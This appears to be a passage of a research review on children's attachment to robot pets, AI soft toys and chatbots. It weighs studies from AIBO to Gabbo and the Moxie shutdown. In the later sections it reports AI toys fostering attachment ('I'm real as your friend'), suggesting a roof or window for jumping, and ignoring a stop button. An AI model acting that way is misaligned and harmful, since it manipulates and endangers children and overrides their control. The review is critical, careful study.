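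Children's willingness to return a favour does not decline in the same steady way. Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, had 147 children aged 5 to 12 play an ultimatum game with a robot and with another child. One player proposes how to divide something, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Taking turns over repeated rounds lets players repay a generous offer or punish a mean one.

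The children reciprocated with the robot much as they did with another child. Those aged eight to ten reciprocated less than younger or older children with both partners. A child can reciprocate a fair offer for strategic reasons, so this doesn't test affection. But the children in the Amsterdam studies were eight and nine, within the age range that reciprocated less, so their cooler response over eight weeks may not predict how a five-year-old would treat the same robot.

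## Robots compared directly with stuffed animals and living dogs

Researchers have compared Sony's robot dog AIBO with both stuffed and real dogs. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of responsiveness, because AIBO also moves by itself, feels hard and looks expensive. But they show how children treat a responsive machine and a more familiar companion under similar conditions.

Jarrett (2009) reports in *What do children make of robot dogs?* that the AIBO in the early studies could follow and kick a pink ball, sit, shake itself, offer a paw and signal moods with lights.

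### What preschoolers said and what they did

For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004), Kahn, Friedman and colleagues saw 80 children for about 45 minutes each. Half were aged 34 to 50 months and half 58 to 74 months. Each child spent part of the session with AIBO and part with a soft stuffed dog of about the same size, and the researchers varied which came first. After two or three minutes of free play, an interviewer began asking questions while the child kept playing.

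Every child answered questions about whether each dog was alive or could die. To save time, the researchers divided the remaining questions between two groups of children. One group answered questions about bodies and minds, such as whether AIBO would eat a dog biscuit or could feel happy. The other answered questions about friendship and morality, such as whether they would want to spend time with AIBO when sad and whether it was OK to hit it.

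Judging by the interviews alone, AIBO's motors and sensors made almost no difference to how the children saw it compared with the stuffed dog. Averaged across the questions of each type, 25 per cent treated AIBO as alive and 20 per cent the stuffed dog, while 66 per cent attributed mental states to AIBO and 64 per cent to the stuffed dog. On friendship, the figures were 76 per cent for AIBO and 82 per cent for the stuffed dog. Most children denied that either dog was alive, so they were not simply saying yes to every question.

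The videos showed something else. Kahn and colleagues counted what the children did with each dog:

| What the children did | Times with AIBO | Times with the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Showed affection, such as stroking, kissing or hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Tried to get a response, such as offering a ball and saying "Kick it!" | 683 | 180 |
| Gave the dog a voice or made it move | 20 | 207 |
| Mistreated it, such as by hitting, squashing or throwing it | 39 | 184 |
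| Startled or shied away | 143 | 1 |
| Explored it, such as by inspecting it or moving its legs | 221 | 150 |

These counts add up to 1,400 for AIBO and 1,032 for the stuffed dog, but the paper gives totals of 1,357 and 1,003. Its discussion also gives 668 attempts to get a response from AIBO instead of 683. On any of these figures, such attempts made up about half of what the children did with AIBO, and the errors are far too small to explain the biggest differences in the table. The difference in exploration is less certain, because the abstract of the later journal version, *Robotic pets in the lives of preschool children* (2006), lists the other four differences but not this one.

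Affection was the only category with no reliable difference. Children stroked and hugged the stuffed dog about as often as the robot that responded to them, which fits the evidence that children can love a blanket. The rough treatment of the stuffed dog doesn't show that children cared less about it. Winnicott thought a comfort object had to survive attacks as well as cuddling, and a soft toy is easier to squash than a hard robot.

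Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children gave similar answers because they were pretending about both dogs. Children who were playing the same game with both should have behaved the same way with both. The researchers take the flinching as evidence that children thought AIBO could be a threat.

The videos don't support a claim that strong. People also flinch at a jack-in-the-box. It makes sense to tell a robot to kick a ball if it can, whatever the child believes about its mind. To make a stuffed dog fetch a toy, a child has to move it herself, whereas AIBO can walk. Much of the table may therefore reflect what each dog could do. A clockwork dog that moved but didn't respond to the child would have been a useful third toy.

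"With a stuffed animal, children tend to have a rich fantasy life," Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, said in the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002). She thought AIBO might blur the line between real and imaginary because it gives off cues that prompt a real social response. Kahn was also concerned about children accepting robots in place of real companions. The counts of how often children gave the dogs a voice or movement support only a narrower claim, that children did much less pretending on the toy's behalf when it could act for itself.

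### AIBO and a living dog

*Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009) compared AIBO with an Australian Shepherd. The 72 children, in groups aged 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 15, spent 45 minutes with each dog.

Children were more likely to credit the living dog than the robot with an animal-like body, a mind, a social life and a claim to moral treatment. They also spent more time touching the dog or within arm's reach of it. This resembles proximity maintenance, but 45 minutes of observation can only show which companion a child finds more attractive.

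Severson and Carlson (2010) report in *Behaving as or behaving as if* that 21 per cent of the children in this study said AIBO was alive, 74 per cent said it could have feelings and 83 per cent said it could be their friend. Nearly half stroked it gently at least once, according to Jarrett, although they also prodded it and picked it up as they would an object. They gave commands to AIBO as readily as to the real dog.

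The children's moral judgements are harder to interpret. Ninety per cent said it would be wrong to destroy AIBO, which cost about $1,500. But Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) point out in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, a later study of a talking robot, that a child might say the same about any expensive computer. Across all the moral questions, 76 per cent of the children granted AIBO moral standing and 86 per cent granted it to the dog.

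Age made less difference than one might expect. Jarrett describes a trend for older children to see AIBO as less real, while Severson and Carlson say the answers did not differ significantly between age groups. Both can be true, since a study with about 24 children in each group could easily miss a modest decline. But children are still willing to call a robot dog a friend after age seven.

All of these children met AIBO only once. In *Comparison of Children's Behavior toward Sony's Robotic Dog AIBO*, Ribi, Yokoyama and Turner (2008) visited 14 children aged three to six in Zurich once a week, for eleven weeks with a real dog and then for eleven weeks with AIBO. The children refused to take part in 18.2 per cent of the sessions with the dog and 30.5 per cent of those with AIBO. But when they did take part, they approached AIBO more often than they had approached the dog.

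The refusals could mean that AIBO was less appealing, but it always came second, and the children may have grown tired of the visits. Reversing the order for half of the children would have helped to separate these explanations. The extra approaches to AIBO do not prove that the children preferred it, because the dog sometimes walked up to them, which left them less need to approach the dog.

### The Huggable trial in a children's hospital

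*Huggable* (Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial with 54 patients aged 3 to 10 at Boston Children's Hospital, most of them on surgical or cancer wards. Each child met one of three versions of a teddy bear called Huggable: a furry robot, an animated character on a tablet or an ordinary plush bear.

All three bears could hold a conversation because a child life specialist, a hospital worker who uses play to help patients cope with treatment, spoke for each one. For the robot and the tablet character, a specialist outside the room watched through a camera, talked in a childlike voice and controlled the bear's movements. For the plush bear, a specialist at the bedside worked it like a puppet. The trial therefore tested whether a bear that seems to talk and move by itself engages children more than one whose puppeteer they can see, not whether a responsive bear engages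 them more than a silent one.

Children played longest and talked most with the robot, less with the tablet character and least with the plush bear. Their families also joined in more with the robot. Children with the robot moved the least at first and became more active as the session went on, but by the end they were only slightly more active than the others. They may have needed time to get used to the robot.

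Children who met the robot also described more positive feelings than those given the plush bear, according to *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan and colleagues, 2019). Boston Children's Hospital's *'Huggable,' a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* reports that 93 per cent of the children who met the robot called it fun and 92 per cent wanted to play with it again. For the plush bear, the figures were 75 and 63 per cent. The tablet character scored about as well as the robot, so a body that a child could touch added little to these two ratings.

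These percentages somewhat overstate how well the robot did. The researchers left out five of the 18 children assigned to it, because of technical faults, trouble with the wristband sensors or fear of the robot. Leaving out a child who feared the robot raises its average. Two specialists, one of them out of sight, also worked with each child in the robot and tablet groups, while only one worked with each child in the plush group. The wristbands recorded skin conductance and other possible signs of stress, which did not differ significantly between the three groups.

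The three specialists who took part told Jeong and colleagues that the plush bear was better than the robot for children who were extremely tired and had no energy for social interaction. A soft toy can lie next to a sick child without requiring the effort of a conversation. The specialists were only three people, but their opinion concerns the moments when Ainsworth thought attachment preferences were easiest to see.

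No child in the trial had a history with the bear, and the researchers did not compare any version with the child's own blanket or soft toy. Some children hugged the robot and offered it a pillow. The hospital describes this as emotional attachment or empathy, but offering a pillow is better evidence of the caregiving system, and a hug after half an hour of play could be affection.

### A month with a dog and a month with AIBO

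Researchers can also compare bonds by measuring hormones, which does not depend on what people say. Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, measured the bonding hormone oxytocin in people who spent a month with a dog and a month with a recent AIBO. The participants were 19 female students aged 18 to 29 at Auburn University in Alabama, so the results provide no direct evidence about children.

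Each woman had twelve sessions with a Labrador and twelve with AIBO, three a week, with the first companion chosen at random. She stroked her companion, played with it and gave it commands. The researchers measured the oxytocin in her urine before and after the first, sixth and last sessions with each companion to see how much it changed.

Klumpe and colleagues conclude that oxytocin release increased over the month with the dogs and decreased with the robots. In their statistical model, the pattern over time did depend on the companion, but they found no significant difference between dog and robot at any of the three sessions. The last session came closest (p = 0.064), but that comparison appears to rest on only eight women. The result justifies little more than running a larger study.

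The women favoured dogs more clearly in the questionnaires. They reported stronger attachment to the dog than to AIBO in a direct comparison, although the difference was not detected in a fuller statistical model. The researchers had adapted the questions from a scale for pet owners, which does not test the four markers. The women gave 38 answers when asked whether a companion robot could be as good as a companion dog, and 79 per cent of those answers were no.

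Dogs had an advantage because all but one of the women had owned a dog and the researchers chose activities that suited dogs. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which people who had lived with a companion robot for more than two months had higher oxytocin than people without one. The two findings don't conflict, because that study compared having a robot with having none, and a robot could be better than nothing but not as good as a dog.

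### A new category, or playing along?

Many children in the AIBO studies said that the robot was not alive but could have feelings and be a friend. Kahn and colleagues suggest that asking whether the robot is alive or not alive may be the wrong question, much as it would be odd to ask whether an orange object is red or yellow. They propose that children may come to see such machines as a basic category of their own, neither living nor non-living. These machines would start actions by themselves, adapt to their surroundings, and have a body and an animal or human persona.

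The clearest support comes from a study by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, who introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a talking humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. After 15 minutes with Robovie, the most common answer, given by 48 per cent of the children, was that it was not a living being, while 14 per cent said it was. The other 38 per cent would not choose, so a large minority found the usual categories inadequate. One child called it "half living, half not".

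The rival explanation is that children are playing along. Severson and Carlson cite research in which about two-thirds of children aged three to seven had imaginary companions, gave toys personalities or acted as characters. A six-year-old who says AIBO is happy may be pretending, as she does when she says her doll is hungry. Adults similarly give a computer more polite feedback when that same computer asks for it, while denying that computers deserve politeness. Some researchers attribute this to habit, others to a shared pretence that people knowingly join.

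Severson and Carlson see a problem with the explanation that children are pretending. A child who invents a personality for a toy controls it completely, but a robot's personality is designed by someone else. The same is true of Batman and Cinderella, and children usually pretend with such characters by acting as them. The argument is suggestive, but it does not rule out pretence, because a child can join a game that someone else started, such as when a friend says the sofa is a ship.

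Children may also be sincerely mistaken about robots, without having formed a new category for them. From about age four, they know that fictional characters are not real, but many still believe in Santa Claus, largely because adults encourage them to. Toy advertising may have a similar influence.

Some evidence suggests that children really are unsure. In Howard and Vick's *Does it bite?* (2010), preschoolers met robots, insects and a real dog. When they were uncertain, they looked to the adult experimenter for guidance rather than to the children they knew. A child who was only pretending would have less reason to check. Faunalytics' *Preschoolers' Interactions With Robots, Insects And A Dog* adds that the children used psychological words only about the real dog and the robot dog, and that what they said sometimes didn't match how they behaved.

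Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon (2004), in *Dogs or Robots*, found that adults saw AIBO as more like a machine than a dog, and that showing children the features that define a robot did not persuade them to agree. The children may still have known that AIBO was not a living dog, just as a child can judge a toy train to be more like a real train than a brick and still know that it is a toy.

To support a new category, Severson and Carlson argue, researchers would need to establish that:

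- children's beliefs about robots cut across the line between living and non-living
- the beliefs are sincere
- children see robots as doing what people or animals do, such as thinking, in a different way
- the beliefs become more refined with age and do not simply disappear
- children who grow up with lifelike robots are more likely to hold them than earlier generations were

The first condition has the most support. Sincerity is the condition that would decide between the two explanations, and researchers could test it fairly simply. Severson and Carlson suggest asking children to sort robots, people and dolls into "pretend", "real" or both, and checking whether the children who are best at pretending credit robots with the most. An interviewer could also say that the game is over and ask again whether the robot is sad. Seeing whether the child would then give up a sticker to cheer it up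 would be more informative than hearing another yes.

Seventy per cent of the 12-year-olds said Robovie had feelings, compared with 43 per cent of the 15-year-olds. The share who said it could be their friend was 87 per cent at 12 and 60 per cent at 15. Each age group was made up of different children, so the comparison doesn't show whether a 12-year-old who believed in Robovie's feelings would still do so at 15.

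Even if children believe robots belong in a new category, that belief would not make their bonds with robots attachments. A teenager may be sure that a robot belongs in a category of its own but never want its company after a bad day.

### From a robot that barks to one that talks

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues asked children questions that come closer to attachment. Eighty-four per cent said they might like to spend time with Robovie if they were lonely, and 55 per cent said they might go to it for comfort if they were sad. Eighty-one per cent felt they would need to comfort Robovie if it said it was sad. These answers suggest that children were more likely to care for the robot than to use it as a safe haven, but they are all predictions made after a single meeting.

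Speech also changes the evidence children have about whether a robot has feelings. AIBO could flash its lights, while Robovie could describe its feelings in words. Just before the interview, Robovie had protested to an adult that her words hurt its feelings and that it was scared. Sixty per cent of the children then said it had feelings, but some may only have been repeating what they had heard it say. Few are likely to have suspected that a person was speaking through the robot, since 81 per cent rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling it.

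Talking did not clearly make a robot a better friend. Seventy-seven per cent of the children said Robovie could be their friend, compared with 83 per cent for AIBO in Melson's study. The children's ages and the procedures differed, so speech may still matter, but these figures are no evidence that children befriend a talking humanoid more readily than a robot dog. In 2004, Kahn and colleagues expected robot animals to be more satisfying than robot humans until machines could imitate people more realistically, because nobody expects full conversation from an animal. Large language models have since made mach   conversation much more realistic.

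The products now on sale do not fit neatly into the proposed category either. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) applies the category to robots and other "embodied personified computational systems", which leaves out a companion chatbot on a phone. A talking soft toy has a body, but if it cannot walk or turn its head, its voice has to create most of the lifelike impression that AIBO created by moving.

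Children might treat a toy like this as they treated both dogs in the preschool study, squashing it and carrying it about like the stuffed dog, and trying to get answers from it as they tried to get AIBO to kick a ball. Or its talking might reduce how much they make up themselves. If a girl decides that her bear is a pirate who hates soup, a talking bear may contradict her by saying that it loves soup. An experiment that switched the same bear's voice on and off could also record how much of the story children still made up themselves.

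## What has been observed with AI toys and chatbots

Researchers have only recently begun to watch children play with soft toys that run on large language models. In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge reported on such toys in children's first five years. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, they video-recorded 14 children at London children's centres as they first played with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. The children were aged three to five and played for only 6 to 15 minutes, according to the recruitment website AcademicJobs.

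*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions at the University of Washington with eight children aged 6 to 11. In small groups, the children played with Gabbo or one of two other Curio toys, Grem and Grok, which have different personalities but the same conversational AI. They also finished comic strips about things that might go wrong with an AI toy. All eight belonged to a group that helps researchers design technology, so they may have been quicker than most children to find fault.

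### Affection and curiosity

The London children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautioned that this might simply reflect their vivid imaginations. Without a silent Gabbo for comparison, it is unclear how much of the affection was due to its talking. In Kahn's study, preschoolers stroked and hugged a stuffed dog about as often as they did AIBO. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a preprint about the same age group, also reports affection, but its methods match those of the Cambridge project, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

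The Washington children began by asking the toys about names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, three children squealed and a girl the researchers call Ivy hugged it. Ivy was later disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, which she wanted "so it can talk to us whenever they want". She seems to have imagined staying in touch with the toy after the session, though she had known it for less than an hour.

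### Wrong answers to feelings and games

When a three-year-old told Gabbo, "I'm sad," the toy misheard. It told the child not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot", suggested carrying on with the fun and asked what to talk about next. The Cambridge researchers note that this may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant. The worry is reasonable, but one exchange cannot show what the child took from it.

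When a five-year-old said, "I love you," the toy Gabbo answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The reply reads like a safety notice for adults, so this looks like a different fault from mishearing a cheerful remark.

Gabbo was also poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's or ignored a child who interrupted, and several children became visibly frustrated. According to the preprint, children also wanted to include other people in the play, which the toy handled badly too.

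Toys with faults like these were still on sale late in 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes a BBC test in which an AI soft toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy.

### From frustration to hostility

The older children in Washington mainly had trouble controlling the toys, which shut down only at the phrase "go to sleep". A boy called Elias tried "go to bed", then asked his toy to go to bed "for like two seconds", but it kept suggesting things to do. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When a girl asked for a story, her toy either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today, as if the conversation were just starting. When two boys asked for music, their toy directed them to Curio's phone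 app, which two boys in another group called "advertising".

Before giving up, the children repeated themselves, spoke louder, shook the toys and banged them on the head. Two said that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa interrupted less and answered faster than their toy. One thought an Alexa with a soft toy's body would be fine, which suggests that the toy's timing bothered him more than its appearance.

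Some children then insulted the toys, calling them "ugly" and "dumb", and joked about throwing them in the ocean. A boy called Joon said he wanted to "kill" Grok, but the toy misheard this as something about killing rocks. The toys stayed friendly throughout and often apologised. Dangol and colleagues think the lack of consequences encouraged the children to go further. This is plausible, but no toy in the study objected to an insult, so there was no comparison. The children were also in groups and may have been showing off to one another.

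Children may be attached to a toy they treat roughly, since they also attack the comfort objects they love. But the Washington children had a complaint that children seldom have about a silent toy. Joon drew Grok in water and explained that it was in "timeout" because it did not work and did not listen.

Two children expressed a similar grievance through the comic strips. In one strip, an AI toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and then throwing it away. Ivy thought it should apologise, and imagined leaving it alone in the playroom and telling it no more secrets. The children were guessing how they would react, but both treated the toy as something that could let them down.

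### What the adult testers found

Common Sense Media had adults test Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. The tests are good evidence of what these toys can say to a child, but because no children took part, they provide no direct evidence of how a child would feel about it.

Some of the replies were much warmer than Gabbo's. When a tester told Miko 3 "I love you" and said they looked forward to their chats, it said that it did too and that the chats "make me so happy". It also agreed to talk all night. When a tester raised a concern about overuse, Bondu replied, "I'm real as your friend". When the tester ignored the toy, it spoke up several times to restart the conversation.

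The testers also heard dangerous advice. One tester, using an account for an eight-year-old, said they liked jumping from high places and asked where else they could try it. Miko 3's suggestions included "your roof, or a window".

Common Sense Media rated 27 per cent of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children. But the testers deliberately raised subjects such as self-harm, so this is not the rate a child would encounter in ordinary play. The organisation compares the figure with a poll of parents whose children used AI toys, in which 4 per cent said the toy had said something inappropriate and a third were unsure. It concludes that the true rate is much higher, but the first figure is a share of replies and the second is a share of parents.

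Common Sense Media's tests, in which adults posed as children, cannot show that the toys "create real attachment in children", as the organisation states. The transcripts show toys encouraging a child to become attached, but not whether children do. The tests also could not confirm that AI toys reduce traditional play, though the organisation says they did.

### How children make sense of the toys

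The Washington children tried to work out what their toys were. They set them hard sums and were pleased when one failed, but a boy called Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". Another boy put two of the toys together to see whether they could hold a conversation, but they only made isolated remarks. Elias called his toy "fake". Children of this age can evidently enjoy a toy's company while remaining suspicious of it, which fits the "dual consciousness" that Ma reports.

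In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) studied children's conversations with characters based on their own toys. In a two-week school workshop, 76 children aged seven to nine each brought in a familiar toy and uploaded its picture to a program called ToyTalk. The children described the toy's job, personality and rules, could choose a voice for it, and then talked or typed to the character on a screen. Most gave their toy a kind personality and a supportive role.

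The children then checked whether the character was right. They most often asked who it was and what it knew, but they also tested its memory and relationships. When an answer did not fit, they usually corrected the character and tried again, and few went back to change its settings. Teachers could make the program give false facts, so some of the mistakes may have been deliberate.

A new AI toy comes with a personality set by its manufacturer, but a child who has had a toy rabbit for six years already has firm ideas about what the rabbit is like. The program Xiao and colleagues used to make a familiar toy talk had only the child's settings and the conversation, not that history. In Hood and Bloom's experiment, children rejected an identical-looking copy of a loved toy, so children might also dislike a voice that gets the toy's past wrong. However, Xiao and colleagues asked for a familiar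 toy, not necessarily one the child was attached to, and did not study whether the talking version was comforting.

Ma's review is still the broadest evidence on chatbots without bodies. It covers users under 18 and includes chatbots for schoolwork and storytelling as well as companionship. It found that users formed social ties of varying kinds, but it did not assess these ties against the four markers.

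The review also found that children explained breakdowns in conversation in human terms. It draws on a theory from the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues that people attribute human traits to things partly to make their behaviour easier to understand and predict. With his "timeout", for example, Joon treated a fault in the toy as disobedience, so the fault seems to have made Grok both less likeable and more humanlike.

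### The four markers in children's play with AI toys

The best evidence of proximity maintenance comes from a single household. In *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) describe how one of them observed two children, aged five and six, with an AI soft toy. The children named it Gremmy, tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed. They kept coming back to it throughout the day, and days later one of the children mentioned something she had learned from it. Returning to the toy fits proximity maintenance, but a few days is too short to rule out novelty as the reason. The bow and the bed are signs of the caregiving system.

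None of these studies tested for separation distress. The Washington children tried harder to switch the toys off than to keep them. Common Sense Media tells parents to watch for distress when children are separated from an AI toy, but it does not describe a child who showed any.

**Safe haven.** The three-year-old who told Gabbo "I'm sad" may have been seeking comfort, which the toy failed to provide. But the child may also have been playing, or curious about what the toy would say. In one of the Washington comic strips, an AI toy calls a child a "cry baby" at a vulnerable moment. A girl called Sofia imagined confronting the toy and then asking her sister for help.

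Other toys might do no better. When Common Sense Media's testers said they were hurt or scared, the toys sometimes suggested talking to a trusted adult, but at other times treated the statement as a game or refused to discuss it. In the organisation's survey, some teenagers reported using AI companions for emotional support, but no one observed what they did when upset.

There is also no evidence that the children used the toy as a secure base, because the toy was usually the thing they were exploring. When Gremmy's battery ran out, it told the five-year-old to find a charger, and he began searching the house. Because he was following an instruction, his search doesn't show that the toy made him more confident to explore.

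### A silent bear and a talking one

If the three-year-old had said "I'm sad" to an ordinary teddy bear, it would have stayed silent, and the child could have imagined that it was sorry or sad too. Gabbo's cheerful reply was the wrong response, and it left the child less to imagine.

The imaginary present is a similar case. With an ordinary bear, the child could have pretended that the bear opened it. Kahn's preschoolers likewise did far more of the pretending for the stuffed dog than for AIBO. Jason Yip, one of the Washington researchers, says in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that children have always used their imagination to make toys move and talk, but that now the toy has an "imitation of imagination". A poor imitation can spoil a game that would have worked with a toy that did nothing.

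A silent bear also stops when the child stops playing, while the Washington children had to find the right phrase to make the AI stop. A stop button may not work either. When one of Common Sense Media's testers pressed stop during an unwanted song, Miko 3 said to check with a grown-up and kept playing the song.

These comparisons favour the silent bear, but a good talking toy might notice that a child has been crying for a long time or suggest fetching her father, which the bear cannot do. A wrong answer may also matter less than adults assume, because a child can ignore what a soft toy says and hold it anyway. The children in Xiao's workshop readily corrected their characters, but they were seven to nine, and a tearful three-year-old is less likely to argue with a toy. The hospital specialists who worked with Huggable preferred the plush bear for children too tired to socialise.

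Goodacre's larger fear is that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult, and get comfort from neither when the toy misunderstands them. The toy did misunderstand children in the Cambridge observations, but finding out whether children would stop going to adults would take much longer than one short play session.

### How little research there is

Together, the Cambridge and Washington studies observed 22 children with generative AI toys from a single company. Neither study followed children at home. The Washington researchers warn that play may change as children get used to a toy, and that children may behave differently without researchers in the room.

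*A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* narrowed 346 search results to seven studies of toys for children aged five and under. These dealt mainly with teaching children about AI, designing toys and users' experiences. The review found little or no evidence about effects on development or mental health. Ma's review, which covered chatbots in general, still excluded 118 of the 178 articles it assessed in full because they involved the wrong population or kind of interaction.

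Policy documents rarely cover relationships either. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital examined more than 30 documents about children and AI from 2020 to 2025, and that 5.26 per cent explored AI's effects on relationship formation and attachment, which would be two documents out of 38. The documents were policy briefs, white papers and reports, so the figure reflects what organisations write about more than what scientists have studied, although Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe it as a share of published research. They also want research on how attachments to conversational AI form and change over time, which could not be examined in the London or Washington sessions.

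Because there is so little data, opinion can be mistaken for evidence. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), a notice from the Cambridge centre that Gibson co-directs, includes possible support for language development among the study's findings. The university's fuller account attributes this idea to some of the early years practitioners the researchers consulted. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a preprint on the views of people working in that sector, reports that they thought AI toys might have a role in language and communication but should not act as friends. They know young children well, but many were judging a new product whose effects nobody had measured.

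### Would better models strengthen the bond?

Several of the faults are technical, and better models and speech recognition should reduce them. A toy could recognize "I'm sad" correctly, handle an interruption, remember that it was in the middle of a story and pretend to open a present. But the BBC's test suggests that newer technology will not reach every toy at once.

Other problems come from a company's choices, which a better model would not settle. When a child says "I love you", a company could have the toy return the affection, as Miko 3 did, or say kindly that it is a toy and cannot love anyone. The company also decides whether the toy sends children to an app or calls out to a child who has stopped talking. Some disappointments come from missing hardware. Elias wanted his toy to laugh when he tickled its toes, which would require a touch sensor.

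Children might bond more strongly with a toy that had fewer faults. In van Straten's review, children tended to feel closer to more responsive robots, and much of the Washington children's hostility followed failures to listen. Reliability should matter most when a toy serves as a safe haven, because a child who gets a sensible answer each time she is upset has more reason to come back than one whose toy changes the subject.

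Conversation is only one of the things that can make a child love a toy. Children form some of their strongest bonds with blankets, which don't respond at all, and those who met Misty, a robot that used a large language model, felt no closer to it than to a favourite toy. A toy that always has something clever to say may also leave a child less to invent, and Logan was uneasy about a soft toy that was good at maths. Better models seem likely to make children talk to these toys for longer and confide in them more, but it is less certain that more children would become attached.

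Researchers could test this directly by giving some families a talking bear that mishears or pauses too long and others a fluent one. ToyTalk already lets a teacher switch factual errors on, and a similar control could produce these faults. Parents would record over several months where the child went for comfort after a fall or a nightmare.

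## What happens when the companion breaks, changes or is switched off

None of the studies of AI toys set out to measure how a child reacts to losing one. But companies have taken talking companions away from children at short notice and changed others while people were still using them.

A child's blanket may get lost, a dog may die, or a robot may go unused because the child has learned to read. An AI companion can also stop responding, or start behaving differently, because of a decision by a company the child has never heard of.

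| What the child loses | What remains | Who or what ends it | Can it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blanket that goes missing | Nothing, or a replacement the child may reject | An accident | Yes, if someone finds it |
| A pet that dies | Photographs and memories | Age, illness or an accident | No |
| A robot the child outgrows | A working robot | The child, gradually | Yes, whenever the child likes |
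| An AI companion that its maker ends or alters | A silent body, or a familiar character that behaves differently | A company | Perhaps, but possibly without its memory |

Some Dutch mothers in Van IJzendoorn's study reported that their toddlers reacted strongly to losing a comfort object, but the study did not measure how long the upset lasted. Outgrowing a comfort object is usually gentler, and according to Winnicott, a healthy child doesn't mourn it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that relationships with AI companions lack a natural endpoint and are vulnerable to "sunsetting", when a company withdraws a product. The paper presents its explanation of how these traits cause harm as hypotheses. Some children may lose interest in an AI companion as they do in other toys.

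### Children's grief for pets

The best evidence on how children fare after a pet dies comes from a large British study of children born in the early 1990s. In *The mental health effects of pet death during childhood*, Crawford, Zhu and colleagues analysed data on 6,260 of them, more than half of whom had lost a pet by age seven. The children's mothers had reported by post several times during those years whether the family had a pet and whether one had died. When the children were eight, the mothers also completed a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, about the children's emotional and behavioural problems.

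After adjusting for family background and the mother's depression, children who had lost a pet scored 0.35 points higher on average than children whose pets were still alive. Adjusting for financial hardship and abuse as well reduced the difference to 0.26 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The bereaved children did not score reliably higher than children who had never had a pet. The child's age when the pet died, how recently it had died and how many pets had died made no clear difference.

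Crawford and colleagues conclude that a pet's death may be traumatic. In their data, it seems to have little lasting effect on the average child by age eight, but the data can't show how badly children grieved at the time. The questionnaire covered only the previous six months, so it would have missed a child who was miserable at five and then recovered. The researchers also didn't know which animal had died or how attached the child was to it, so they counted a goldfish's death the same as a dog's.

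Even if the average effect is small, a few children may take the loss very hard. *Are children and dogs best friends?*, a review of research on children and dogs, notes that a pet's death may be a child's first significant loss and that children express grief differently from adults. In *No pets allowed*, Hyland (2026) surveyed 975 adults in the United Kingdom and estimated the rate of prolonged grief disorder after a pet's death at 7.5 per cent. This disorder is a lasting and disabling form of grief. Even if losing an AI companion were as painful as losing a pet, most children would probably recover, and a few might need more help.

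### The Moxie shutdown

Moxie was a small blue robot with an animated face. The American company Embodied released it in 2020 for children aged five to ten. It told jokes, played games and talked with children about their interests and feelings. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), it sold for $799 and needed a constant connection to an AI system on remote servers. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* adds that Embodied had designed it with autistic children in mind.

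In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing. A lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute, and the company could not find another in time. It told families in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working within days and that it could not offer refunds. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service without warning, and it described the notice it gave as a courtesy.

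Embodied included a letter from the "Global Robotics Lab" to help parents explain the closure in an age-appropriate way. The company would have no staff left to answer questions, so parents had to handle the rest of the conversation themselves.

Owners soon posted videos of their goodbyes. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes several in which children cried as their parents tried to explain why Moxie would no longer speak to them. In another, an owner named Heather asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie agreed, "that way we can keep chatting". It then told her it loved her and invited her to share a memory before they said goodbye. A child might have taken "keep chatting" to mean that the robot would still talk after the shutdown.

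The videos show that some children were upset, but not how common the distress was or how long it lasted. Parents are more likely to film and post a sobbing child than a calm one, and the first news reports were published too early to cover how the children felt a month later. Some children may have been reacting to a parent's tears, or to hearing that a friend was about to die.

The robots lasted longer than Embodied had predicted. The company developed OpenMoxie, software that let families run Moxie from their own computers. Robots Around the House's *Moxie Christmas Miracle* gives the planned release date as 17 January 2025, and Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* gives 30 January as the latest date the company's servers would close. A child who said a tearful goodbye in December could therefore have found Moxie still talking in January.

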